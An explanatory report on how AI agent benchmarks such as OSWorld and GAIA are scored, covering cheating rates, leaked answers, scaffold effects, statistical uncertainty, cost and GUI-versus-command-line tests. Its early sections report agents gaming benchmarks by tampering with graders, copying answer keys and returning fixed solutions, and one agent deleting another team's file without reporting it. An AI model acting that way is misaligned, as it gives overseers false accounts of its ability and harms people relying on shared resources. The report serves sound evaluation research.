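The models that Kouremetis studied had an average pass rate of 41.5%, which falls to 26.1% after removing the 37.1% of passes that involved cheating. Their real ability may be higher, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. The 37.1% also includes solutions that agents found online, so not all of it comes from gaps in checkers. Cybersecurity tasks reward finding ways around barriers, so agents may cheat less often on tasks such as editing a spreadsheet.

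### How much models differ

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on how often they cheat when completing ordinary tasks. The models with the seven lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. These are some of the results, which Gray Swan and InternetUA report:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
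| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs with cheating in each scenario, then averages the 25 shares. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would therefore score 4%. A single scenario could explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models, but not the gap between those three models and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

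The definition of cheating is also broad. It includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. That would be a serious problem at work, but it differs from copying an answer to a GAIA question.

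These rates therefore can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks. A model that cheats in 8% of these runs may cheat more or less often on OSWorld, and some of its attempts may fail, so its score there isn't necessarily eight points too high. But models differ so much in how often they cheat that a ranking by raw scores could favour those that cheat most, particularly if a benchmark has many gaps and nobody reviews the successful runs.

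### Withheld answers, canaries and blocked websites

Withholding the answers stops an agent from copying the official key, as long as the server that stores it is secure. It also makes tuning an agent to particular questions harder, because developers can't check each answer themselves. It does little to stop an agent from using facts its model learned in training, or solutions that other people post.

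Restricting access to a dataset is a weaker protection, because anyone who gets access can upload a copy. HLE and GPQA were both restricted on Hugging Face, but Han and colleagues traced the leaks to unrestricted copies that other users had made.

A canary string is a unique piece of text that benchmark designers put in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. It works only if every copy includes the string and developers look for it. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA from which somebody had removed it. Canary strings also don't stop an agent from opening a page that contains one during a test, unless the agent's search tool checks for them.

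Blocking known websites takes little effort and clearly reduced contamination in the Perplexity experiment. But the list of blocked sites has to be updated as new copies, papers that print example questions, and forum posts appear. Blocking too many sites can also remove pages an agent legitimately needs. Han and colleagues recommend combining several filters, checking the retrieved text for exact benchmark questions, and publishing the details. Without those details, readers can't tell whether two agents had access to the same web.

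On self-hosted sites, an agent has no need to search elsewhere, so designers can instead allow only the websites that a task requires, as Dong and colleagues recommend. On the live web, finding information is part of the ability being tested, so they recommend putting dates on tasks and answers. They also warn that developers may train later models on records of earlier tests, which could teach those models the answers even if the website never exposed them.

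### New questions

Regularly replacing questions is the best available defence against answers learned in training, as the results on LiveBrowseComp suggest. It also helps stop agents from finding copies of the questions online, because nobody has had time to post the new ones.

Preparing such questions takes a lot of work. Three people independently checked each LiveBrowseComp question, and a fourth reviewed their work. The researchers also had four models make eight attempts at each question, so that people could look for other answers that fit the clues. The protection is still temporary, because models trained later may learn the same facts.

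Writing new questions also doesn't fix a weak checker. A new spreadsheet task with an incomplete check can be as easy to exploit as an old one, so OSWorld 2.0's reviewers looked for gaps in the checks.

### Reading the logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that researchers have to examine what agents did as well as their final scores. They read hundreds of records from public benchmarks and compared their findings with reports from safety organisations. In the records, they found agents looking up benchmark answers, returning fixed solutions and changing the code that graded them, none of which a pass or fail alone would reveal.

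They argue mainly that designers can't anticipate every shortcut. A better checker closes the known gaps, but a stronger agent may find others. They also reply to the objection that only outcomes matter. If one agent solves a task and another copies the answer, the outcomes are identical, but only the first agent is likely to succeed on a similar task.

Logs can also show that a score is too low. In a case study of τ-bench's airline tasks, Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks made the benchmark understate the best agents' reliability (success in all five attempts) by nearly 50%. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard project had a different problem with the same tasks, because one of its scaffolds leaked data to the agents. The project discovered the leak only by analysing the logs after it had paid for the runs, and it excluded the results.

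The log has to include the full instructions as well as the agent's actions, so that a reviewer can tell whether a shortcut was allowed. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts a run as cheating if the model goes beyond the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An agent may be right to look up a fact to answer a GAIA question, but not to look up the benchmark's answer key.

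Reading every log takes a long time, so researchers often use another model to flag suspicious runs. AISI refined its model several times to reduce false accusations and tested it on cases that people had found, but still treats its results as a lower estimate. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each successful case of cheating that its tool found, which removes false accusations, but warns that the tool may have missed some cases.

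Another approach is to plant shortcuts that software can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this in a set of programming and command-line tasks. The software records each use of a planted shortcut, so nobody has to interpret the agent's reasoning. The count is reliable for planted shortcuts, but an agent may also use others.

Logs are least useful for detecting remembered answers, because an agent that searches to confirm what it remembers can look much like one that makes a sensible guess. LiveBrowseComp traces where each search term first appeared, which helps but can't show whether the model learned the information from the benchmark or from somewhere else.

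Publishing logs lets outsiders check a score, but it can also expose the questions and answers to future agents. A reasonable compromise would be to give independent reviewers the complete logs while a test is in use, and to publish the logs after the designers have replaced its questions.

### Does GAIA resist gaming?

Mialon and colleagues argued that GAIA is hard to game because its answers don't appear online in plain text, random guesses rarely succeed, and anyone can read an agent's reasoning afterwards. The argument about guessing still holds.

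GAIA also gives agents little opportunity to manipulate the checker. They submit a short answer, and the grading takes place outside their environment. An OSWorld agent has more opportunity because it controls the computer that the checker later inspects.

The argument about plain text is much weaker than it was in 2023, because the answers to the validation questions are public and the history of HLE shows how easily copies spread. The hidden test answers are better protected. The LiveBrowseComp experiment showed that models can answer some GAIA questions without looking anything up. The experiment probably used the validation questions, since their answers are public, so some of these successes may come from leaked answers and others from general knowledge.

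GAIA's score doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning, which is useful only if somebody publishes and reads it. GAIA therefore resists guessing and tampering well, but an agent can still score by recalling answers or finding them online during the test. None of these studies shows how much recalled or found answers contributed to the 93.4% that the leading system scored on the hidden test set in June 2026. To find out, reviewers would need to run that system's models on the same questions without tools and search its logs for copies of the benchmark.

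## How much of a score is due to the model?

Even a score earned without cheating is only partly due to the model. Leaderboards often list a result under a model's name, but it also depends on the scaffold, the tools, the step budget and the amount of money spent. Chance also affects the score, because a benchmark has a limited number of tasks and an agent may fail today at a task it completed yesterday.

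### One model, two scaffolds

Princeton researchers studied these choices in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, published in October 2025. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, including GAIA and Online-Mind2Web, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Earlier results were hard to compare because four or more of these models had been tested with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. The project's software accepts any scaffold that can take a task and return an answer. It spreads the tasks over hundreds of virtual machines and records the cost of every call to a model. The researchers could therefore change the model, the scaffold or the benchmark while keeping the other two fixed.

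Princeton HAL's website has GAIA results for its own Generalist Agent, a scaffold that works on several benchmarks, and for Open Deep Research, a scaffold that specialises in web research. It lists these scores for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini on the 165 validation questions, each from a single run with high reasoning effort.

| Model | Generalist Agent | Open Deep Research |
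|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.2% ($122) | 35.8% ($114) |
| o4-mini | 54.5% ($59) | 55.8% ($185) |

A researcher who used only the Generalist Agent would conclude that Claude was ten points better, but Claude was twenty points worse with Open Deep Research.

Without high reasoning effort, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56.4% for $131 with one scaffold and 37.0% for $415 with the other. Comparing the 64.2% with the 37.0% would mix the effects of the scaffold and the reasoning setting. Nine combinations of model and reasoning setting have scores with both scaffolds. The two scores differ by 13 points on average, though GPT-4.1's differ by less than one point.

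*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical agents, divides such differences with the formula

score = μ + α + β + γ + ε,

where μ is the overall average, α is the effect of the model, β is the effect of the scaffold, γ is the interaction (how well this scaffold suits this model), and ε is variation between runs. In the table above, μ is 52.6%. The two models' averages differ by only 5 points and the two scaffolds' by 14, while the interaction moves each score up or down by another 7. Squaring and adding these effects attributes about 6% of the variation to the model, 43% to the scaffold and 51% to the interaction. This pair of models is an extreme case, and with one run each, the interaction also includes some chance. But it shows how a table of model names can mislead even if every score in it is correct.

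### Newer models and other kinds of task

The models in that comparison are now old, and stronger models might depend less on their scaffolds. Newer results are mixed. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 50 OSWorld tasks, once through a simple scaffold that calls the model directly and once through OpenAI's Codex.

| Reasoning effort | Direct | Codex |
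|---|---|---|
| Low | 61.8% in 74 s | 75.6% in 145 s |
| Medium | 75.6% in 119 s | 67.6% in 189 s |
| High | 81.6% in 161 s | 79.6% in 325 s |

Codex was 14 points better at low effort and eight points worse at medium effort. Each task is worth two points here, so the eight-point gap is about four tasks and could be chance.

Scaffolds can also affect scores on coding and fixed-tool tests. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on τ-bench's retail tasks ranged from 40.0% to 66.7% across scaffolds, but only 15 tasks were used, so the gap is four tasks.

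*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) provides the best evidence that scaffolds matter little. It tested three models with three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Two models each scored about the same with every scaffold, but the third, Inkling, scored six to eight points lower with one of them. Coding agents work mostly through a terminal, so their scaffolds may differ less than web-agent scaffolds, which show the model different versions of a page.

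Some scaffold effects are bugs. Aggarwal and colleagues found that when Gemini issued a command to scroll down by five clicks of the mouse wheel, its scaffold scrolled up by 600. A scaffold for Qwen3.5 released the control key before the click that needed it. In both cases the model had chosen the right action, but any resulting failure on a benchmark would have lowered its score.

### Steps, tools and attempts

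An agent that reaches its step budget fails the task even if it was close to finishing. When XLANG Lab reran agents on OSWorld-Verified in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0% by itself, depending on the step budget. Two scaffolds built on o3, GTA1 and Agent S2.5, reached 53.1% and 56.0%. Such scaffolds may also contain a second model that finds the right place to click, so part of the higher score can come from that model rather than from the rest of the scaffold.

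The same step budget also allows some agents to do more than others, since one step can contain several actions. In the CUA-Speedrun tests, GPT-6 Astra at low effort averaged 19 actions in six steps, while one version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 used 114 in nine steps.

More reasoning also uses more computing power, but it does not always help. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* made 36 comparisons between lower and higher reasoning effort, and in 21 of them the higher setting did no better. The benefit depends on the tasks. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on the selected OSWorld tasks at both low and medium effort, but on OSWorld 2.0 its score rose from 35.3% at low effort to 59.9% at medium.

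Developers can also buy a higher score with extra attempts, as Agent S3 did when it selected from ten runs of each task.

### How uncertain is one score?

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks its designers could have written. If an agent passes a share p of n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Example | Score | Tasks | Margin | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
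| GAIA validation set | 64.8% | 165 | ±7.3 points | 58% to 72% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 83.5% | 361 | ±3.8 points | 80% to 87% |
| OSWorld 2.0, binary completion | 20.6% | 108 | ±7.6 points | 13% to 28% |

To halve the margin of error, designers need four times as many tasks. GAIA's validation set would need 660 questions to bring it below four points. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. It leaves out faulty checkers, leaked answers and changes to websites, so the real uncertainty is usually larger.

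These margins make many leaderboard positions meaningless. On the Princeton project's GAIA list, the first three entries scored 64.8%, 64.2% and 62.8%. The first answered one more question correctly than the second, and a slightly different set of questions could easily reverse their order. If several agents are equally good, the one in first place is probably the luckiest, so its score will tend to fall when somebody repeats the test.

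Two agents that answered the same questions allow a more precise comparison. Only the questions on which they disagree matter. If the first agent alone answered b questions correctly and the second alone answered c, the difference between their scores is (b − c)/n, with a margin of about

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The first and fifth entries on the GAIA list answered 107 and 95 questions correctly, a difference of 7.3 points. If exactly one of the two agents was right on 30 questions, the first on 21 and the second on nine, the margin of error would be 6.4 points and the first agent would probably be better. If there were 60 such questions, split 36 to 24, the margin of error would be 9.1 points and the lead could be chance. Readers can't tell from the totals which case applies, which is a good reason to publish the result for every question.

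### Once in five tries, or every time?

Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one agent always passes the same 80% of tasks and never passes the rest, while another has an 80% chance of passing each task. Over five attempts at each task, the first agent passes the same 80% every time. The second passes nearly all of the tasks at least once (1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%) but only a third of them every time (0.8⁵ = 33%). The second agent is more useful to a programmer who can test five drafts and keep the best, but the first would be safer for a company that lets an agent send invoices unattended, as long as the company knows which tasks to give it.

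GPT-6 Astra behaved more like the first agent in the CUA-Speedrun tests. In five runs on the same 50 OSWorld tasks, it earned full credit every time on 42 tasks (84%), four times on two and never on six, so it succeeded at least once on 88% of the tasks. Its average score, which includes partial credit, had a standard deviation of only 1.8 points across the runs. But the sampling margin on 50 tasks is about eight points, so a stable score can still be a poor estimate of how the agent would do on other tasks.

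Agents are less consistent on GAIA. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of the 165 questions. If an agent answers a question correctly in a share p of its attempts, its consistency on that question is

(2p − 1)².

A question's consistency score is 1 if all five attempts have the same result, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. In Princeton HAL's published results, the most accurate agent answered 79.2% of the questions correctly on average and had a consistency of 0.84. It must therefore have had mixed results on between 17% and 25% of the questions. If it got each of those right four times out of five, it answered 59% of all questions correctly every time and 84% at least once.

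A high consistency score means little if accuracy is low. One agent answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly but scored 0.84 for consistency, because it nearly always failed the same ones. Another agent was 62.8% accurate but scored 0.60 for consistency, so its results were mixed on at least two fifths of the questions.

Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each question without changing its meaning. The most accurate agent kept 88% of its accuracy, which would reduce a score of 79.2% to about 70%. They then asked agents how confident they were in their answers. The same agent reported higher confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so a user could not easily tell which answers to check.

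The researchers conclude that overall reliability hardly improved on GAIA over two years of new models, though it improved more on τ-bench. Their overall figure gives equal weight to consistency, confidence and resistance to small changes, which is a judgement call. They used only one scaffold per benchmark, and another might be more consistent. They also turned off randomness in word choice where the model allowed it, so ordinary use may be more variable. Some of the variation on GAIA could also come from changes in search results.

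Measuring how reliable an agent is on a single task takes many runs. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, treat the success rate on each task as unknown and update their estimate after every run. If every rate from 0 to 100% is considered equally likely beforehand, then after one success there is a 95% chance that the true rate is between 16% and 99%. After five successes in five runs, the range is still 54% to almost 100%.

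Running every task many times is expensive, so one method is to choose each next task by where another run would most reduce the uncertainty. On GAIA and a household simulation, this took about 43% fewer runs than spreading them evenly across tasks. The GAIA test used only 27 questions and one small model, so the saving may differ elsewhere.

### Ranking models or ranking systems

GAIA lets developers choose the scaffold and tools, so it tests whole systems. This suits people choosing an assistant, who will use the model and scaffold together. It also lets developers show what a model can do with suitable tools. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared its generalist scaffold with specialised ones, using the same models. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a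 short coding benchmark. Requiring the generalist scaffold would have understated what most of those models could do.

A fixed scaffold makes the cause of an improvement easier to identify. If a company releases a new model and a new scaffold together and its score rises by ten points, outsiders can't tell how much of the rise is due to the model. A fixed public scaffold also lets other researchers repeat the test. However, a given scaffold may suit some models better than others. On Online-Mind2Web, Claude models did better with Browser Use and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so fixing either scaffold would have favoured one company.

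Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how well the Princeton data support each kind of ranking. They used 29,923 runs covering 54 models (counting each reasoning setting separately) and 13 scaffolds. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, they define reliability as

M / (M + T/n + S/a + E/(na)).

M is the variance of the lasting differences between models. T and S describe how much a model's advantage changes from task to task and from scaffold to scaffold. E is the remaining variation, n is the number of tasks and a is the number of scaffolds. A reliability of 1 would mean the ranking depends only on lasting differences between the models.

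Adding tasks reduces T/n and E/(na) but leaves S/a unchanged. If M and S are equal and there are two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or 67%, even with infinitely many tasks. With five scaffolds, the limit rises to 83%.

Across the nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete systems but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking models. Online-Mind2Web was the least reliable for ranking models, and adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise its reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Money for a larger benchmark would be better spent on testing the same models with more scaffolds. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75.

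These estimates come from only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, and their uncertainty is large. They also depend on which models are in the ranking, since close competitors are harder for any test to separate. But they support ranking complete systems when choosing a product, and testing with several scaffolds before claiming that one model is better than another.

### Cost and speed

An agent that scores one point higher may cost several times as much. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* therefore plots accuracy against cost and draws a line, the Pareto frontier, through the agents that are most accurate for their cost. These GAIA results from 2025 show how quickly the gains from spending more can shrink.

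| Agent, with the Generalist Agent scaffold | Score | Cost of all 165 questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.4% | $5 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 58.2% | $73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high effort | 64.2% | $122 |
| Claude Opus 4, high effort | 64.8% | $666 |

Claude Opus 4 answered one more question than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and cost $543 more. One run with Claude Opus 4.1 cost $1,307 but scored 28.5%, less than DeepSeek V3.

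Dollar costs go out of date quickly. The price of o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. A report should therefore also give the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

Speed is harder to compare because it depends on the computers that run the test. For CUA-Speedrun, Aggarwal and colleagues ran every agent on the same kind of virtual machine. They timed each agent from when it received the instruction until it finished or reached its limit, leaving out setup and grading. To make testing cheaper, they reduced OSWorld to 50 tasks. They removed tasks that needed live public websites, then looked for a small set that preserved the scores and ranking of the agents they already had results for. For models not used to choose the tasks, the estimated scores were off by about two points on average.

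Agents with the same score differed in speed and cost. Kimi K3 at its highest effort and GPT-6 Astra at high effort both scored 89.6%, but Kimi took 444 seconds per task and Astra took 101. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort matched the highest score, 91.6%, for $0.11 per task. Astra at its highest effort took the same time but cost $0.71 per task.

Raising Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning effort from low to medium cut its time per task from 492 seconds to 268, because at low effort it kept repeating actions that didn't work. Its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. A faster connection to the computer made GPT-6 Astra slower. The time spent carrying out actions and returning screenshots, excluding pauses the agent asked for, fell from almost 13 seconds per task to less than one, but the total time rose from 90 seconds to 99. The agent was receiving screenshots before menus had opened, so it had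 to wait or look again.

The times also depend on how busy each company's servers were during the test. Small differences between models may therefore disappear on another day, but a fourfold difference probably won't.

### What a report must state

For readers to judge whether two scores are comparable, each report needs to give:

- The exact model, its provider and its reasoning setting. The Princeton researchers found that some providers had replaced a model without changing its name, and that resellers could serve compressed versions.
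- The scaffold and its version, with the prompts, tools and any second model it uses.
- The benchmark version, the dates of the runs and the number of tasks. GPT-5's score of 62.80% on the Princeton GAIA list isn't possible with 165 questions, but it matches 103 out of 164, so the test probably left one out.
- The limits on steps, time and spending, and what counts as a step.
- The number of runs, and whether the score is an average, the best run or a selection from several attempts.
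- The grading method, and whether the score includes partial credit.
- The margin of error and the result for each task.
- The average cost, tokens and time per task, including failed runs.

If two reported runs differ only in the model, the difference between their scores is evidence about the models, at least with that scaffold. If the scaffold or budget also differs, the scores are evidence about the two systems as a whole, and comparing the models requires a new run under matching conditions.

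## What do these tests show that fixed-tool tests miss, and does it carry over to work?

Even a fully reported score doesn't show which abilities an agent needed to earn it. Supporters of open-ended tests can point to five abilities that a fixed list of functions makes easier or unnecessary: finding a route to the goal, choosing tools, reading screens, recovering from surprises, and recognising that a task is impossible. The evidence that the tests measure these abilities is strongest for finding a route and weakest for recovering from surprises.

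### How much of OSWorld needs the screen?

OSWorld lets an agent see the desktop and control the mouse, but Epoch AI's review found that almost half of its tasks need little or no use of the graphical interface, so it tests screen reading less than it seems to. One reviewer examined all 361 tasks that don't involve Google Drive, and another gave a second opinion on a random sample. The review's percentages reflect how often the two agreed.

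| Finding | Share of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A terminal alone is enough | About 15% | Force a frozen word processor to quit from the command line |
| Scripts can replace much of the clicking | A further 30% | Fill each blank cell in a table with the value above it |
| The task has a serious error | About 10% | The answer key has 24.93, but the reviewers calculated 25.27 |
| The task depends on live data | About 10% | Find the cheapest hotel in New York for next weekend |

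The first two rows describe what an agent could do, not how often agents do it. An agent could in principle score about 45% while hardly using the graphical interface, so progress up to that level could have come mostly from better scripting. Claude Fable 5 had reached 86% by August 2026. Even if it passed every task in the first two rows, it must also have passed about three quarters of the others (41 of the remaining 55 percentage points). The true share may be somewhat lower, because an agent can pass an impossible task by giving up, but an agent that couldn't use windows and menus would not score 86%.

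The reviewers also found that interpreting the instruction was often the hardest part of a task. In one task, the user wants the first text box on a slide aligned to the right. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the task's slides, several boxes also form a single group. One reviewer considered the task hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed what the designers wanted. The more a reviewer knew about the usual standards for slides, images or code, the less ambiguous the instructions seemed.

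Guessing what a user means is a useful skill for an assistant, but it differs from operating a computer. A real assistant could also ask them, but the original OSWorld has no user to answer.

Some errors make a task harder and others make it easier. One task is to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th, but the checker also requires noon on both days. Another is to zoom out "a little bit" from 260%, and the checker accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. The maintainers have kept correcting such problems. They changed about 10% of the instructions between the large update of July 2025 and the review, so even two scores on the verified version may not come from identical tasks.

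### Is a script a legitimate solution?

A user who wants blank cells filled in probably doesn't care whether the agent types each value or writes a Python script. Xie and colleagues let agents use the terminal for this reason, and Epoch AI considers terminal tasks appropriate in a broad test of computer use. Agents may also write scripts without being encouraged to. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 installed two Python packages for handling tables, although its scaffold had no separate tool for running code.

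Scripting is a problem when a company presents the score as evidence that its agent can operate a graphical interface. A script can edit a spreadsheet file, but it is of little use with a hospital program that stores its records in an undocumented format. A script may also bypass warnings and checks that a person using the application would have seen.

Reporting scores both with and without a command line would avoid most of the confusion. *CUA-Universe* (2026) compares an agent using only the graphical interface with the same agent using a command line as well, on 244 OSWorld tasks that exclude those about the operating system itself and those involving several applications. With the command line, the agent solved 41 more tasks, raising its success rate by about 17 percentage points. The higher score is more relevant to someone choosing an assistant for ordinary office files, and the lower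 one to someone whose software has no command line.

### Finding a route that nobody has prepared

A function such as `book_ticket` carries out steps that a programmer has already worked out. In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured how much such functions help by running three GPT-4o agents on WebArena's copies of websites. One could only browse, one could call the websites' APIs and write code, and one could do both.

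| Site | Browsing | APIs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (code projects) | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Shop administration | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Reddit copy (forum) | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| **All tasks** | **14.8%** | **29.2%** | **38.9%** |

One task asks how many commits (saved changes) one person made to a software project. The browsing agent scrolled through a long list until it had used all 15 of its steps, then wrongly answered that there were none. The API agent found the number with three lines of code.

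But somebody has to provide the functions. The GitLab copy had 988, while the forum had only 18 at first and none for voting on a post. When the researchers wrote 13 more, the API agent's score there rose from 9.4% to 18.9%. In a random sample of 100 tasks, half were impossible with the available APIs alone. In one, a user wanted to delete all the negative reviews of a pair of running shorts, but the shop had no function for reviews. The agent with both interfaces used an API to find the product's page and the browser to delete the reviews.

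The best models are now far ahead of GPT-4o and would probably browse much better, but the same functions would still be missing.

A larger study, *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), supports this. The researchers wrote 440 tasks in 18 applications that agents could attempt in two ways. GUI agents saw screenshots and could use only the mouse and keyboard. CLI (command-line interface) agents had to make their changes with a library of prepared commands for each application, which makes their half of the study close to a fixed-tool test. The goals, starting states and checkers were the same for both.

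The best GUI agent, using GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best CLI agent, using the newer GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. The researchers then added missing commands and repaired others, and the CLI score rose to 69.3%. They used the checkers to find what was missing, so 69.3% is closer to an upper limit than to what a user would get. Still, the increase shows that most of the CLI agent's problem was an incomplete set of tools.

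The agents also failed for different reasons. Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed runs by each of the two best agents. In 93.8% of the CLI agent's failures, the main cause was commands that were missing or didn't work as described. In 61.3% of the GUI agent's failures, the cause was carrying out a sequence wrongly, such as applying steps in the wrong order, missing a confirmation or stopping early. In the other 38.7%, it didn't find the right menu or control. This is good evidence that open-ended tests measure route-finding, because the GUI agent had access to everything the application could do, and its failures came mostly from not working out or completing the steps.

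Clicking may no longer be much of a handicap for recent models. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built programs that let an agent move through a simulated building or mark objects in a video. They gave the same model the same operations in two forms, as buttons on a screen and as text functions.

| Task | Text functions | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions through a building | 83.9 | 85.2 |
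| Finding a place by talking to a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Marking parts of objects in a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Marking moving objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

The scores differed by at most four points, and neither interface was consistently better. The tasks are unusual for a computer-use agent, and the researchers designed the screens themselves, so the buttons may have been easier to find than in ordinary software. But the result fits the explanation that large gaps between interfaces now come mainly from what each one lets the agent do. Aggarwal and Welleck also cite a 2026 test by NeoCognition in which the strongest agents did at least as well through the screen as through APIs.

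The choice of tasks can decide which interface appears better. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested phone agents on 45 tasks chosen because commands should suit them, such as filtering many items by several conditions. It reports that every agent using only commands beat every agent using the screen, though the best completed only 68.9% of the tasks. On *OpenComputer* (2026), the source of many of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, GUI agents passed more often on 343 tasks that both kinds of agent could attempt. The CLI agent was much faster, at 141 seconds per task compared with 288 and 622 for two GUI agents.

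### Choosing between a tool and a click

GAIA leaves the choice of tools open, but its score doesn't measure that choice separately. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that GAIA isn't a fine-grained test of tool use.

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *OSWorld-MCP*. They gave agents 158 tools for the applications in OSWorld through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. At every step, an agent could either use the mouse and keyboard or call a tool. For instance, installing an extension in a code editor takes at least four steps with the mouse but one with the right tool. The researchers judged that at least one tool would make the work more efficient in 250 of the 361 tasks.

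These are some of their results with a budget of 50 steps, averaged over three runs:

| Model | GUI only | GUI and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The last three models scored almost the same when they could use only the graphical interface. With tools, Gemini and o3 roughly doubled their scores, while Qwen2.5-VL hardly improved. A GUI-only test would have missed this difference, just as a fixed-tool test can miss differences in how well agents use a screen.

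The researchers also calculated a tool invocation rate,

TIR = (n_t + n_g) / N.

Here n_t counts the tasks in which a tool would help and the agent used one and succeeded, n_g counts those in which no tool would help and the agent succeeded without one, and N is the total number of tasks. Jia and colleagues describe the best rate, Claude's 36.3%, as low, and conclude that models still have trouble deciding when to use tools.

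But the rate counts a good choice only when the agent also completes the task, so it can't be higher than the agent's accuracy. Claude completed 43.3% of the tasks and its rate was 36.3%, so it made the choice that the researchers considered right in about 84% of its successful runs. The rate is low mainly because Claude failed so many tasks, and some of those failures may have had nothing to do with choosing a tool.

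More tools also made it harder to choose the right one. The scaffold normally showed the agent only the tools relevant to the current application. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 at once lowered its accuracy with 15 steps from 20.5% to 15.5%. Shuffling the list instead raised accuracy from 20.5% to 22.7%, although a two-point change could be chance.

The gains in the table may be somewhat overstated. The researchers got 72 of their 264 candidate tools by having o3 write code to solve OSWorld tasks. Reviewers removed tools that were too specific, but the remaining ones may still suit this benchmark better than the tools that come with ordinary software.

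### Surprises and impossible tasks

Most tasks in the original OSWorld contain no planned surprise. One agent may meet a pop-up or a slow page that another doesn't, so the score is weak evidence of how well either recovers. GAIA has the same problem on the live web, and its checker can't distinguish an agent that recovered from a broken page from one that never met it. OSWorld 2.0's mid-task messages and the controlled changes in EnvOS are better tests because every agent can face the same change. But Claude Opus 5's opposite results on the two EnvOS tasks show that a few such tasks can't establish a general ability to recover.

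Like OSWorld, the fixed-tool tests τ-bench and the Berkeley leaderboard include requests on which the agent should not act. Recognising an impossible task is harder in OSWorld in one respect, because the agent has to rule out every menu and command on a computer instead of a short list of functions.

An agent can earn credit in any of these tests by giving up too easily, so designers also have to report how often it gives up on tasks that can be done.

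### Software that offers no API

Many hospitals, public offices and accounting departments still depend on old programs that are expensive to replace and offer few functions for other software to call. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 28 tasks in such Windows programs and some ordinary ones, such as Notepad. Experts confirmed that 18 of the tasks, including adding a dental patient and setting up a payroll, resemble real work.

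To find out what an agent leaves behind when it fails, the researchers compared files, database records and other parts of the computer before and after each run. If an agent stopped without changing anything it shouldn't have, someone could try the task again, but if it left a wrong patient record, someone would first have to notice and correct it.

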